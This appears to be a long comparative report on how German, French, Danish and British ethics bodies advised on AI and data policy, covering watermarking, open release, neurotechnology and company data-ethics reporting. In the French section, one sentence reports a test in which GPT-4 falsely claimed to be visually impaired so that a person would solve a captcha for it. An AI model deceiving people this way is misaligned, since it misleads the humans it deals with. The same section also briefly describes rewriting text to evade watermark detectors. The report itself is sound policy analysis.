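The council's description of the legal gap is convincing. The Digital Services Act protects minors on platforms that publish users' content, which most chatbots do not do. The AI Act applies to chatbots, but the council found no explicit, easily usable rule in it on protecting minors. The German states' treaty on youth media protection does not fully cover systems whose output depends on what an individual user types. A 13-year-old who sees a post encouraging self-harm on a social network therefore has clearer legal protection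 than one who reads the same words from a chatbot.

To close the gap, the council wanted lawmakers to update youth protection law for generative AI and to ban features that encourage excessive use, for adults as well. It recommended three stages of age control:

1. Parents enter a child's age when they set up a phone, and the phone blocks unsuitable content and functions.
2. Where a service needs more certainty, the phone checks the age itself, from a camera image or an official document, and passes on only the information that the user is old enough.
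3. For pornography and similar content, the user proves their age with the EU's digital wallet, provided that it protects privacy.

The opinion contradicted parties that have the power to legislate, so later German law could help show how much influence the council has, but EU law makes this harder to judge. The council noted that member states are probably not allowed to impose stricter duties on platforms to protect minors than the Digital Services Act does. If Germany never introduces a minimum age of its own, either European law or the council's advice could be the reason. New German rules for chatbots would be better evidence of the council's influence, since most chatbots fall outside that Act, although the rules would still have to be compatible with the AI Act.

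### Neurotechnology

In January 2025 the council chose neurotechnology as one of the first two subjects for full opinions in its new term. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) attributes the subject's urgency mainly to progress in AI and device design. Brain-computer interfaces and intelligent prostheses were once used in specialist clinics, but headsets that record brain activity may soon be common for gaming, wellbeing or improving work performance. The council plans to examine how to protect mental privacy and autonomy, who should have access to the technology and how to keep it safe in the long term. It was still working on the opinion in July 2026, according to its *Infobrief* (2026).

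These devices will be hard to fit into the 2023 account of action, which assumes that one can tell the person from the machine. Suppose a program misreads a patient's brain signals and the patient's artificial hand knocks over a glass. The patient did not act, because they did not intend this, and by the council's definition the program did not act either. Whether the manufacturer, the clinic or the patient should be held responsible then depends on what each could have foreseen and prevented.

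## France's digital ethics committees and generative AI

Two French ethics committees adopted a joint opinion on neurotechnology in February 2026, while the German Ethics Council was still working on the subject. One, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), has advised on biology and medicine since 1983. The other, which deals only with digital technology, grew out of a pilot committee that wrote an opinion on generative AI in 2023.

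### From a pilot committee to a permanent one

France's pilot digital ethics committee, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), began in December 2019 on the prime minister's initiative. It worked under the authority of the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), whose president was also a member of the CNPEN. In four and a half years it issued nine opinions, some jointly with the CCNE, on subjects such as chatbots, automated vehicles, facial recognition and health data.

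A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced the pilot with a permanent committee, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN). The CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) describes a president and 20 members with three-year terms, renewable once. Ten of the members are chosen for their expertise in digital ethics, and government ministers propose seven of these. Six more come from research, two from civil society and one from each of the two highest courts. The committee can choose its own subjects and also takes questions from the president of the Republic, ministers, universities and some foundations. The decree, quoted by Kirchner (2025) in *Libertés de penser et de s'exprimer*, attaches the committee to the prime minister but makes it independent in its work.

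In a statement welcoming the new committee, the CCNE (2024) called France the first nation with a national committee of this kind. Denmark founded its Data Ethics Council in 2019, so the claim depends on whether a data ethics council counts as a digital ethics committee.

The new committee's president, Claude Kirchner, who had directed the pilot, took office in February 2025, according to the CCNEN (2025). The prime minister did not appoint the members until September, in the *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination* (2025). The committee therefore had no members for more than 15 months, during which the AI Act's first bans and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply. Six of the 20 members listed in *Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination de ses membres* (2025) had sat on the pilot, which provides some continuity.

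The government also set up a council for AI and digital technology (CIANum) in 2025 to succeed the Conseil national du numérique, which dated from 2011. According to the DITP, the government's directorate for public-sector reform, CIANum advises the government, helps define France's positions in Europe and abroad, and issues independent opinions. The earlier council's statement of purpose includes French and European competitiveness among the aims to balance against digital risks. The CCNEN's decree gives it no part in defining French positions. For example, CIANum might consider what France should argue for in Brussels on the release of open models, while the CCNEN would consider whether and when releasing them is ethically acceptable. In practice the two overlap, and CIANum proposed one of the CCNEN's members.

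### How the pilot committee understood language models

On 20 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, asked the CNPEN for an opinion on generative AI. The committee adopted Opinion 7, *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), on 30 June, just over four months after the request. The German Ethics Council took far longer to produce its opinion on humans and machines.

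The working group heard only seven people. Three were government officials, one worked for the national supercomputing agency, and three came from Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. None of them represented teachers, consumers or workers, although the opinion has a section on education.

The opinion focuses on text. The CNPEN defined a foundation model as a large neural network, trained on a large amount of unlabelled data, that developers can adapt to a new task with little extra data. The AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model" covers much the same thing. Software first cuts text into tokens, often fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens from similar contexts have similar lists. Models like those behind ChatGPT are trained to predict the next token, and they write by producing one likely token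 after another.

The CNPEN concluded from this that the models handle numbers without grasping what words mean to people, and that readers supply the meaning. It gave the example of LaMDA, a Google model, which correctly told a user that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin never landed on the Moon but said a few answers later that he had brought back Moon rocks. The committee thought this lack of understanding might not matter in a poem but could be disastrous in advice on a critical decision.

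The German Ethics Council had also denied that machines understand, with a much longer argument about reason and the body. The CNPEN's argument is easier to question, because its account of training relies on the linguistic hypothesis that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If that is right, a model that captures the contexts may capture part of the meaning. The committee answered that only humans connect words to the real world. The Gagarin example shows that the model was unreliable, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands, because people who understand a language also contradict themselves.

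### Users who see a person in the machine

The CNPEN distinguished three qualities that users attribute to language models: knowledge, emotions and moral character. A chatbot may seem to know medicine, feel sorry for a patient and be kind. The committee thought people form these impressions even when they know they are talking to a program. They may then confide private matters or company secrets, or follow advice that worsens an existing psychological problem.

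The committee therefore recommended (C7) that providers build in controls and filters to reduce such impressions, and that they warn users about them. It had little faith in warnings alone, since users may ignore the notice under ChatGPT's answers that they may contain errors. But in C2 it told developers to restrict their models only as far as proven risks justify, and elsewhere it said that filters can resemble censorship. The opinion doesn't explain how a provider should make a chatbot seem less human without altering its language more than necessary.

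The same standard of proven risk is poorly suited to what the CNPEN called emergent behaviours, which appear in large models but not in small ones and are hard to predict. In one test, a person solved a captcha for GPT-4 after the model generated a false claim that it was visually impaired. The CNPEN described this as an "illusion" of lying because it held that the model had no intentions. That distinction hardly matters to the person, who believed the claim and acted on it.

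The committee did take the practical problem seriously. Under C8, developers must study emergent behaviours before they release a foundation model, possibly with an independent team that attacks the model to find its weaknesses, and must publish the results when they release it. Several other recommendations are also quite specific:

- Developers should measure known biases with standard tests and publish the results at release (C5).
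- They should respect the diversity of languages and study how a dominant language affects answers in others (C9). In BLOOM, a European model that the CNPEN praised, English made up 30% of the training text and French 12.9%.
- They should let users adjust how often a model picks less likely words (C10).
- France should create a research and training centre on AI, science and society (G1), as well as a platform for sharing good and bad practices and an agency to monitor them (G3).
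- Schools should consider introducing generative AI only after studies of its effects on teaching and children's cognitive development (G5).

Ten recommendations concern design and research, and twelve concern governance. The committee dismissed artificial general intelligence as an unattainable goal that distracted from concrete problems, and it said little about severe harms from more capable models.

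### Watermarks

The CNPEN wanted developers to put watermarks in generated content (C6) and lawmakers to make this compulsory (G4). Its reason, closely related to its view of language, was that when a text deceives or manipulates someone, people must be able to tell whether it has an author who can answer for it or whether a program produced it and they have to look for the people behind the program.

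A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. In a simple version of one method the CNPEN cites, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. A person who writes 200 tokens without knowing the rule will take about 100 from the favoured halves, and only rarely more than 115. If a detector counts 150, the text almost certainly carries the watermark. Short texts are much harder to identify, because in a text of ten tokens, eight or more would come from the favoured halves by chance about one time in 18. The CNPEN therefore asked for watermarks only in outputs that are long and elaborate enough.

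The committee said a watermark should be robust, so that people cannot easily remove it, and interoperable, so that the same software can check texts from different companies' models. It considered these requirements hard to reconcile. One difficulty is that anyone with access to a detector can keep rewriting a text until the detector no longer flags it. The committee wanted teachers and students to have detection software similar to plagiarism checkers, and that access would let many potential cheats do this.

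The committee admitted that nobody could guarantee watermarks would work, but still considered a legal duty necessary. Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher and physicist who was one of the opinion's three lead authors, had already argued for watermarks in a 2022 paper that the opinion cites.

### Open release and legal responsibility

Open release makes watermarking even harder, since people who download a model can often run it without the part of the software that adds the watermark. The CNPEN still supported open release because it expected more researchers to find flaws and more companies to compete.

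The CNPEN was also aware of the risk of misuse. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of automated disinformation, until others reproduced it about six months later. This suggests that secrecy only delays misuse, although a delay can be useful if developers use it to develop safeguards. The CNPEN compared the dilemma to one in biology, where researchers sometimes have to decide whether to publish work that could also cause harm.

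The committee's recommendation G6 makes open release conditional on developers being aware of the risks, and calls for explicit criteria for transparency and evaluation. Awareness is a weak condition, because a developer can understand a risk and release the model anyway. The criteria could constrain developers more, but the committee didn't specify them or say who should apply them.

G7 is much stricter about commercial models. The CNPEN wanted the AI Act to treat all generative AI systems, and all foundation models on the market, as high-risk. Releasing a model under a non-commercial licence would not count as putting it on the market, but would still carry duties of transparency and evaluation. The CNPEN was more cautious in its press release of 5 July, where it said it tended to regard such systems as high-risk.

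Classifying all generative AI systems as high-risk would be simple, and it would prevent a model's developer from leaving all the duties to the companies that build on the model. But it would put a program that writes birthday poems in the same category as one that sorts job applications, even though the committee had said that a machine's lack of understanding may not matter in a poem.

The CNPEN held that a machine is not a moral agent and must never count as a person. Recommendation G8 assigns legal responsibility to the providers of foundation models and to those who deploy specific applications built on them. Moral responsibility extends further, to the people who design the models and develop the applications. If a health insurer's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the insurer and the company that supplied the model could both be legally responsible, while the engineers would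 share the moral responsibility. The CNPEN thought users can also bear some responsibility, and left the division to be worked out case by case.

### What later became law

The table compares the main recommendations with the final AI Act of 2024 and related EU law.

| Recommendation | Later EU law | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory watermarks (C6, G4) | Art. 50(2): generated content must carry a machine-readable mark | Adopted |
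| Controls on human-like impressions (C7) | Art. 50(1): people must learn that they are dealing with AI | Largely left out |
| Published tests of emergent behaviour (C8) | Art. 55: adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Partly adopted |
| Conditions for open release (G6) | Art. 53(2): open-source models have fewer duties, unless they pose systemic risk | Partly adopted |
| High-risk status for commercial models (G7) | Arts. 53 and 55: separate duties for general-purpose models | Not adopted |
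| Legal responsibility of providers and deployers (G8) | Duties for both in the AI Act; 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software | Partly adopted |
| Environmental metric and more transparency (G12) | Annex XI: technical documentation must include energy use | Partly adopted |

"Systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

The watermarking rule is the closest match. Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, which covers both of the CNPEN's requirements. The rule now applies to both new and older systems. The CNPEN could have influenced the final wording, because negotiators settled it after the committee published its opinion. But robustness and interoperability are standard engineering aims, and large American AI companies promised the White House in July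 2023 that they would develop watermarking. Without a citation or a negotiator's account, the similarity does not establish that the CNPEN influenced the rule.

On foundation models, the CNPEN was partly reacting to lawmakers. It noted that the Council had added general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in 2022 and that the European Parliament had voted for specific duties for foundation models in June 2023. The committee adopted its opinion that same month, so it can't have been the source of those duties. Its own proposal, to classify foundation models as high-risk, failed, and in the talks that autumn the French government argued against binding rules for them.

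The documented links are all on the French side. Barrot requested the opinion, the working group heard the government's AI coordinator and an official from the economy ministry, and the CNPEN wrote that it wanted to contribute to the debate on the AI Act. French officials had the opportunity to use the advice, but these links don't show that they did.

The CNPEN proposed lighter treatment for models with a non-commercial licence. The Act's exemption for open models instead requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences limited to non-commercial use. A research laboratory that forbids commercial use of its model might therefore have more duties under the Act than it would have had under the CNPEN's proposal.

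The rule on chatbots also falls well short of C7. It requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but the CNPEN argued that people attribute human qualities to machines even when they know they are dealing with one.

French law has a narrower rule on generated content. A digital safety law of 21 May 2024, which Barrot had introduced as a bill, made it a crime to publish AI-generated images or audio of someone without their consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled. Like the CNPEN's opinion, the rule is meant to keep human and machine-made content distinct. But it places the duty on whoever publishes the content rather than on the developer, and it doesn't cover written text, the opinion's main subject.

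### The permanent committee's work

As of December 2026, the CCNEN did not appear to have published an opinion on general-purpose models or on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. CIANum had discussed agents in a February note, *Les intelligences artificielles à l'heure de la vague agentique* (2026). In July, CIANum and the data protection authority CNIL published a note on what agents mean for personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *France* (2026).

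In October 2025, Kirchner presented an organisation chart showing CCNEN working groups on young people, innovation and Europe. The CCNE (2026) also issued a declaration on young people and social media. In the October presentation, Kirchner described a conflict between free expression and free thought. Someone who floods a person's sources of information with slanted messages may be exercising free expression, but leaves that person less able to think freely. Digital technology makes this possible on a very large scale.

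The CCNEN wrote its first opinion, *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques*, with the CCNE, and they published it on 7 April 2026. It is numbered Opinion 10, continuing the numbering of the pilot, which had helped to start the work. The opinion covers devices that measure or change brain activity, nearly all of which use digital technology and often AI. The committees didn't expect current or upcoming devices to read thoughts in the ordinary sense, and preferred to focus on proven results and realistic uses.

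The committees supported medical uses, such as restoring speech to paralysed patients, but worried about what happens after an operation. A manufacturer may go bankrupt and leave patients with implants that nobody can maintain. Patients may also feel changed by brain stimulation, and the opinion quotes one who asked, "Am I still myself?"

Outside medicine and research, the committees wanted firm prohibitions:

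- Nobody should use invasive devices without a validated medical reason.
- Children and adolescents should not use any digital neurotechnology, including at school or for leisure.
- Companies should not feed neural data into recommendation algorithms for any purpose.
- Devices should not turn brain signals into bets, purchases or other financial decisions.

The last ban exists because a device might detect a decision before the person is fully aware of it. Someone bidding in an online auction may start to respond and then change their mind, but a device that acts on the first signal removes the chance to reconsider. The committees were protecting a person's control over their own decision, a form of human control that comes before any supervision of the machine.

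The ban on recommendation algorithms is harder to justify in every case. It would rule out a headset that chooses calmer music when its owner is tense, even if the owner wants this and the data never leave the device. The committees' best argument is that people can't control their neural data the way they control their clicks, and that nobody yet knows exactly what the data reveal.

CCNE and CCNEN described the AI Act as forbidding any use of AI to influence behaviour, though its ban on manipulation covers only techniques that cause significant harm. They wanted a similar restriction for brain-computer interfaces, whether or not these contain AI. This would close a gap, since a headset that follows simple fixed rules could influence its wearer without being an AI system under the Act.

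These proposals have a clear route into French law. The *Rapport d'activité 2023-2024* notes that since 2011 the CCNE has had to organise public debates before any revision of the bioethics laws. Both committees asked for neurotechnology to be part of the next revision. The pilot had no comparable role when it advised on the AI Act.

French criminal law on discrimination already mentions data from brain imaging. The committees want to add the words "and other techniques for measuring brain activity" to article 225-3 of the penal code, to cover, for example, electrode headsets that employers use to test job applicants. They also want article 225-1 to list neural data as a ground of discrimination, whether or not the data concern a person's health. If parliament adopts this wording, it will be unusually easy to trace to the committees, and much better evidence of their influence than the two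 general requirements for watermarks.

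## Denmark's Data Ethics Council and the company reporting duty

The Danish government appointed an expert group on data ethics on 12 March 2018, four months before Germany's Data Ethics Commission. The group focused on business, and one of its tasks was to consider whether Danish companies could make responsible data use a competitive advantage, according to the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *The Danish Government appoints new expert group on data ethics* (2018). Five of its 12 members ran companies, including the telecoms operator TDC and the retail chain Matas, and only two were professors. The chair, Christiane Vejlø, headed a media company.

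In *Data for the Benefit of the People* (2018), the Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics defined data ethics as acting to ensure that nobody uses knowledge from data against the legitimate interests of a person or group. The group said this responsibility goes beyond data protection law such as the GDPR. One of its six values was that "human dignity outweighs profit", which it took to include not exploiting data against users' long-term interests.

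This is a much broader and weaker idea of dignity than the German one. An app that tempts people to stay up too late may well harm their long-term interests, but no German court would call that a violation of Article 1. The Danish group also ranked dignity above profit but not above every other good.

### Nine recommendations

The group handed over its final report on 22 November 2018, according to the ministry's *9 recommendations to strengthen Danish businesses in the responsible use of data* (2018). Its main proposals were:

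- an independent council for data ethics
- a yearly statement by the largest companies on their data ethics policies
- a seal for products that meet ethical requirements for data
- an oath for company directors and for employees who work with data
- a digital toolbox with guidelines and examples
- a rule that public authorities may buy or develop only data-ethical systems

The other three concerned public education, support for start-ups and Denmark's international profile. The oath consists mostly of questions, such as how the company makes sure its use of data doesn't mislead or addict users. A company could therefore take it without promising any particular answer.

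The council, the seal and the yearly statement were all introduced, but the council's emphasis differed from what the group had proposed. The group wanted it to support new business models, maintain the oath and help develop the seal. The government announced a data ethics council on 24 October, a month before the group's final report, and Research Professional News reported that it would mainly deal with how public authorities use data. The idea may still have come from the group's draft, which had gone to another government advisory forum in September.

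The government launched the council in 2019. *Denmark*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, presents the council and a labelling scheme as part of the national AI strategy. The European Commission mentioned a prototype of the label in its White Paper, before the label came out in 2021 as the D-seal. The D-seal is voluntary and also covers IT security.

Only the yearly statement became a legal duty. The Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen), which helps administer company law, wrote in *Store danske virksomheders arbejde med dataetik* (2022) that a majority in parliament introduced the duty on the expert group's recommendation. The group had wanted Denmark to be the first country with such a rule, so lawmakers are unlikely to have copied it from elsewhere. This is better evidence of influence than any linking the German commission to the AI Act.

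### What section 99d requires

Parliament passed the rule on 26 May 2020 as an amendment to the Financial Statements Act. Under Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven (Krav om rapportering af dataetik)* (2020), it took effect on 1 July 2020 and applied to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2021. The consolidated Act published in March 2026 on Retsinformation, the official legal database, still has the same wording.

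Section 99d applies to large companies. When the duty began, a company was large if it exceeded two of three limits for two years in a row: assets of 156 million kroner (about 21 million euros), turnover of 313 million kroner, and 250 full-time employees. Retsinformation's *Lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven, revisorloven og forskellige andre love* (2024) implements an EU directive that raised the size limits. Listed companies and state-owned public limited companies must follow the rules for large companies whatever their size.

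A company with a data ethics policy must describe the policy and the company's work on data ethics in the management review, the part of the annual report where managers comment on the year. A company without a policy must explain why. A parent company can report for its whole group, in which case a subsidiary only needs to say which parent has reported and where. Under the Act, companies may also publish the statement on their website and refer to it in the annual report.

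Danish officials call this model "comply or explain". The term usually means that companies must follow a code or explain why they don't, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed such a code for algorithms. The Danish Act is not based on a code. A company can comply by having a policy of any kind, because the Act does not define data ethics or list topics that a policy must cover. It also does not specify which reasons for having no policy are good enough.

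### A company without a policy

A building materials wholesaler with 300 employees and a turnover of 500 million kroner breaks the law if it has no data ethics policy and does not mention this in its annual report.

The next year, the company complies with section 99d by adding one sentence, which says it has no policy because it sells only to other businesses, complies with the GDPR and doesn't use AI. All three reasons come from real annual reports that the Business Authority read. The first is weaker than it looks. Companies gave it to show that they hold no personal data, but a firm with 300 employees holds personal data on all of them.

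In the third year the wholesaler buys software that ranks job applicants. It can no longer write that it doesn't use AI, but it can still give either of the other two reasons. It could also adopt half a page of principles about treating data properly, which would count as a policy. Either way, Section 99d would not require it to test the software for bias or tell applicants that it is used. Those duties have to come from other laws, such as the GDPR and, from December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules.

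### How companies responded

The government has studied the statements twice. In the first study, the Business Authority randomly selected 100 annual reports from the first year of the duty and coded them by hand. It found that 63 companies had a policy and another seven planned one. It also interviewed 12 companies, all of which had a policy.

In *Dataetik i store danske virksomheder 2023* (2024), the Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) then examined all 3,673 reports by large companies from the first two years. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to find and classify the statements, checked samples by hand and dropped categories that the model could not classify reliably. The agency warned that its figures are not directly comparable with those of the earlier study.

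| | Reports published in 2022 | Reports published in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 1,791 | 1,882 |
| Has a data ethics policy | 50% | 51% |
| Explains why it has none | 35% | 34% |
| Neither | 15% | 16% |

Almost 300 companies were in the last group in 2023. Some of them did not mention data ethics at all, and others referred to a website where the agency could find no policy. Practice differed a lot between industries. In information and communication, 70% of companies had a policy, compared with 33% in construction.

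Of the companies that explained why they had no data ethics policy, 53% cited their compliance with the GDPR and 49% said they did not use AI. The expert group had defined data ethics as what a company does beyond data protection law, so citing GDPR compliance does not address what such a policy is meant to cover. The existing policies also stay close to data protection law, with 92% containing elements of the GDPR, although a policy can include these and still go further. Only 30% of the policies mention AI, which means that about 15% of all large companies have a policy that does.

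Digitaliseringsstyrelsen did not assess the quality of the statements, because the Act does not specify what they should contain. It also pointed out that a statement in an annual report does not prove that managers give data ethics continuing attention, and that some companies may think about data ethics without using the term.

Most of the evidence about conduct comes from the interviews, and it is mixed. Several companies had set up committees from different departments while writing their policies, and planned for them to keep meeting to discuss difficult cases. Others said writing the policy had started a useful discussion. But in several companies one lawyer, who usually dealt with the GDPR, had written the policy alone. One interviewee had not yet sent the policy to colleagues because more urgent work had come up. Another called the duty an administrative burden and said the policy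 contained nothing the company wasn't already doing. Only 5% of the 100 annual reports set out concrete goals and measures for putting the policy into practice.

Some of the best examples of ethical conduct had little to do with the law. For years before the reporting duty existed, one retailer had kept a list of products that its recommendation software was to ignore, so that customers would not see suggestions based on intimate purchases. Another company had decided to stop selling data, but the study does not link that decision to section 99d.

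The authority had approached about 40 companies, so the 12 that took part were also probably more interested in data ethics than most. If they had done little to put their policies into practice, the average company is unlikely to have done more. The duty produced disclosure and led some companies to write a policy they would not otherwise have had, but there is little evidence that it changed what many of them do with data.

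A better test would compare companies just above the size limits with similar ones just below. The limits rose in 2024, so researchers could also check whether companies that no longer have to report keep their policies.

### The arguments for and against disclosure

The Danish Expert Group on Data Ethics had a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. In 2018 there was no agreement on what responsible use of data required of a company, so a detailed law might have set the wrong rules. If companies disclosed their own policies, investors, customers and business partners could compare them and pressure the worst companies. Denmark had used the same method since 2009, when it required about 1,200 large companies to report on their social responsibility.

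A published policy can also make a company easier to hold to account. In 2023, 17% of the policies stated that the company did not sell or share customer data with third parties. If a journalist discovers that one of these companies has sold such data, they can quote the company's own promise, and breaking that promise is harder to excuse than breaching a general principle.

Market pressure works only if outsiders read the statements and can compare them. Section 99d makes comparison difficult because it lets each company decide what data ethics means, and only 5% of companies in the 2022 sample had defined the term. The interviewed companies reported little interest from their boards, and one interviewee explained that the board dealt mainly with risks and saw none here. Some companies asked for templates and criteria for measuring themselves. Common criteria would make the statements comparable,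 but they would also begin to prescribe what companies should do, which the expert group had wanted to avoid.

Business associations object mainly to the paperwork. In *Sæt dataetikken i system* (2024), the insurers' association Forsikring & Pension encouraged its members to adopt data ethics policies at board level and report on them openly. A year later it asked the government to exempt companies that already report on sustainability, because they had to cover data ethics under two sets of rules. The business ministry (Erhvervsministeriet) replied in its *Høringsnotat vedrørende lovforslag om ændring af årsregnskabsloven* (2025), which described section 99d as a special Danish rule and promised to look at the request when the ministry adapted Danish law to simpler EU reporting requirements. The expert group had hoped that going first would give Danish companies an advantage, but seven years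 later the absence of similar rules in other countries counted against section 99d.

By August 2026 the duty was at risk of repeal. The government had proposed dropping the data ethics reporting requirement for financial companies, which falls under separate accounting rules. In a draft of those rules that Finans Danmark, the banking association, published, the requirement covered companies with at least 500 employees or listed securities. Finans Danmark supported dropping it in its *Høringssvar til udkast til ny hovedbekendtgørelse om finansielle rapporter for kreditinstitutter* (2026) and wrote that the change mirrored changes to the Financial Statements Act, which suggests that section 99d of that Act would be repealed too. The draft bill amending the Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Landbrug & Fødevarer's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lov om ændring af årsregnskabsloven*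 (2026). Section 99d is the clearest case of a Danish ethics recommendation becoming law, and if parliament removes it, it will have applied for six financial years.

### The Council's work on AI

The Data Ethics Council (Dataetisk Råd) still advises the government under the same name, with Johan Busse as chair. The contact address on its letters suggests that it now shares a secretariat with other Danish ethics bodies. Its recent work on AI mostly concerns the public sector, as the government intended in 2018.

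During the 2024–25 parliamentary session, Dataetisk Råd published a long report on the risk of errors when public authorities use generative AI. The report covers how authorities can check the output, including through human review, and how much checking is ethically necessary. Human review can cancel out the time saved by using AI. For example, if a program summarises a 60-page case file, an official can only be sure that nothing important is missing by reading all 60 pages.

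In the accompanying brief for politicians, Dataetisk Råd proposed a public national register of every generative AI system that authorities use. Each entry would describe the system's purpose, technical design, any further training and its role in the authority's work. The AI Act's database is mainly for high-risk systems, so a chatbot that helps officials draft letters would normally appear only in the Danish register. The proposal is specific enough that it would be easy to tell whether politicians had adopted it.

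In spring 2025 the Council ran a project on AI in health and welfare. It drew on the results when the ministry for the elderly consulted it on legislation to give AI in elderly care a clear legal basis. The Council welcomed the aim but wanted the ministry to consider the ethical questions thoroughly.

The Council published an explainer on algorithmic bias on 11 September 2026, written with the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and a research centre on discrimination at Aarhus University. The press release, Dataetisk Råd's *Algoritmer kan forskelsbehandle* (2026), distinguishes four ways an algorithm can treat groups differently: by using data about the group, by assessing groups differently, by being more accurate for one group, or by making different kinds of error. Removing one form of differential treatment can make another worse.

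Suppose, for example, that a municipality uses software to find elderly people who need extra help. It assesses 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 200 need help in the first district and 100 in the second. In both districts, the software flags 80% of the people who need help and 10% of those who don't. In the first district it flags 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so two thirds of its flags are right. In the second it flags 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, so fewer than half are right. To make the flags equally reliable while still finding 80% of those in need, the municipality would have to cut the wrong flags in the second district to 40. The software would then wrongly flag about 4% of the people there who don't need help, compared with 10% in the first district.

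Busse concluded that authorities and companies must understand which forms of bias they are accepting when they start using an algorithm. Section 99d, as it stands, would let a large company leave that choice out of its annual report.

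## The United Kingdom's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

In 2017 the British government promised a body to advise it on data and AI. It set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018, the same year Denmark and Germany appointed their own experts. The government intended the Centre to become permanent, with a statute to protect its independence. The statute was never enacted, and in January 2025 the government divided the Centre's work among three teams of civil servants.

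### The promise of a statute

The UK government consulted on its plans for the Centre in June 2018. It wrote that a statutory footing would be "critical in building the Centre's long term capacity, independence and authority". The minister Margot James said in a parliamentary debate that the Centre would in due course be "totally independent of the Government".

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) sets out the Centre's final terms of reference. The Centre was to look for gaps in regulation, identify good practice and advise the government on policy and legislation. Until Parliament established it by statute, it would be an advisory committee of the department, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair, Roger Taylor, answered to the Secretary of State, and the two had to agree on each year's work programme.

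Some businesses that responded to the consultation feared that the Centre would pay too much attention to ethics and too little to innovation. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry could not challenge unethical practice. The government replied that ethics and innovation support each other, but it also told the Centre to consider how its advice would affect Britain's attractiveness to investors. Before recommending a ban on a type of hiring software, for example, the Centre would have had to consider lost investment as well as harm to applicants.

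The German Ethics Council can choose its own subjects, and only parliament can change the law that established it. But the British plan was stronger in one respect, because the government promised to answer the Centre's substantive recommendations within six months, whereas the German council has no right to a reply. The Secretary of State was also to lay the Centre's annual report before Parliament. A later minister could withdraw these commitments, however, because they were made in a policy document.

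In September 2021 John Whittingdale, the media and data minister, announced in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) that the Centre's status as an expert committee was "adequate" and that the government was not planning to give it a statutory basis for the time being. The Centre would no longer report to Parliament separately from its department. Its primary role would be "operationalising government's data and AI policy", which meant helping organisations put ideas such as transparency into practice. Whittingdale justified this by saying that an internal review had shown a need for more active support for responsible innovation.

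That may well have been useful to a local council buying its first algorithm. But a unit whose main job is to carry out a policy is badly placed to criticise it in public. The new board could not make up for this, because it had no final say over what the Centre published.

### The 2020 review of bias

The Centre's main work is its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which dates from the earlier period. The board, which was more prominent then, wrote the preface. The government commissioned the review in 2018, and the pandemic delayed it until 27 November 2020. It covers significant decisions about individuals in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *CDEI publishes final report on bias and algorithms*, the Centre chose these sectors because they had a history of bias and were using more algorithms.

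The Centre concluded that algorithmic bias cannot be separated from biased decision-making in general, according to SCL's *CDEI* (2020). One reason is that algorithms often learn from past human decisions. Suppose an employer deletes every applicant's sex from its old hiring records and trains software on them. If managers used to reject people with career breaks, the software can learn to do the same, which would disadvantage women because more women than men have such breaks.

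The review also found that organisations should actively use data to identify and reduce bias, as the law firm Slaughter and May reported in *CDEI publishes review into bias in algorithmic decision making*. One reason is that leaving out sensitive data can hide discrimination, even though it may look fairer. If 500 men and 500 women apply, all equally qualified, and the software shortlists 150 of the men (30%) and 90 of the women (18%), an employer that keeps no data on sex will never notice the gap.

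Looking at bias in decisions generally also partly answers Bitkom's complaint that the German Data Ethics Commission judged algorithms without considering how people would make the same decisions. If the employer's managers would have shortlisted only 75 of the women, the software is an improvement, though still unfair.

One of the review's three independent advisers thought it did "not go far enough". In *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020), which the Institute for the Future of Work published on the same day as the review, the adviser blamed the terms of reference. The government had asked about "bias", a contested word that people mainly associate with individual prejudice. The adviser thought it essential to stop algorithms from amplifying historic inequalities.

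One problem can occur without the other. Hiring software might predict which applicants will stay in a job for two years, with equal accuracy for every district. If people from a poor district leave sooner because the buses are unreliable, the employer will keep rejecting them, even though a statistical test of the software's accuracy would show nothing wrong.

### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

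The review's best-known recommendation was a "mandatory transparency obligation" for public bodies that use algorithms in significant decisions about people. As the Global Government Forum reported in *UK review urges mandatory transparency on use of algorithms in public sector* (2020), each body would have to publish how it decided to use the algorithm, the type of algorithm, how it was used and the steps taken to ensure fair treatment.

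The public had reason to care about the issue because, in the summer of 2020, an algorithm used to estimate grades for pupils whose exams were cancelled during the pandemic had favoured private schools over state schools. Taylor, the Centre's chair, also chaired Ofqual, the exams regulator responsible for the algorithm.

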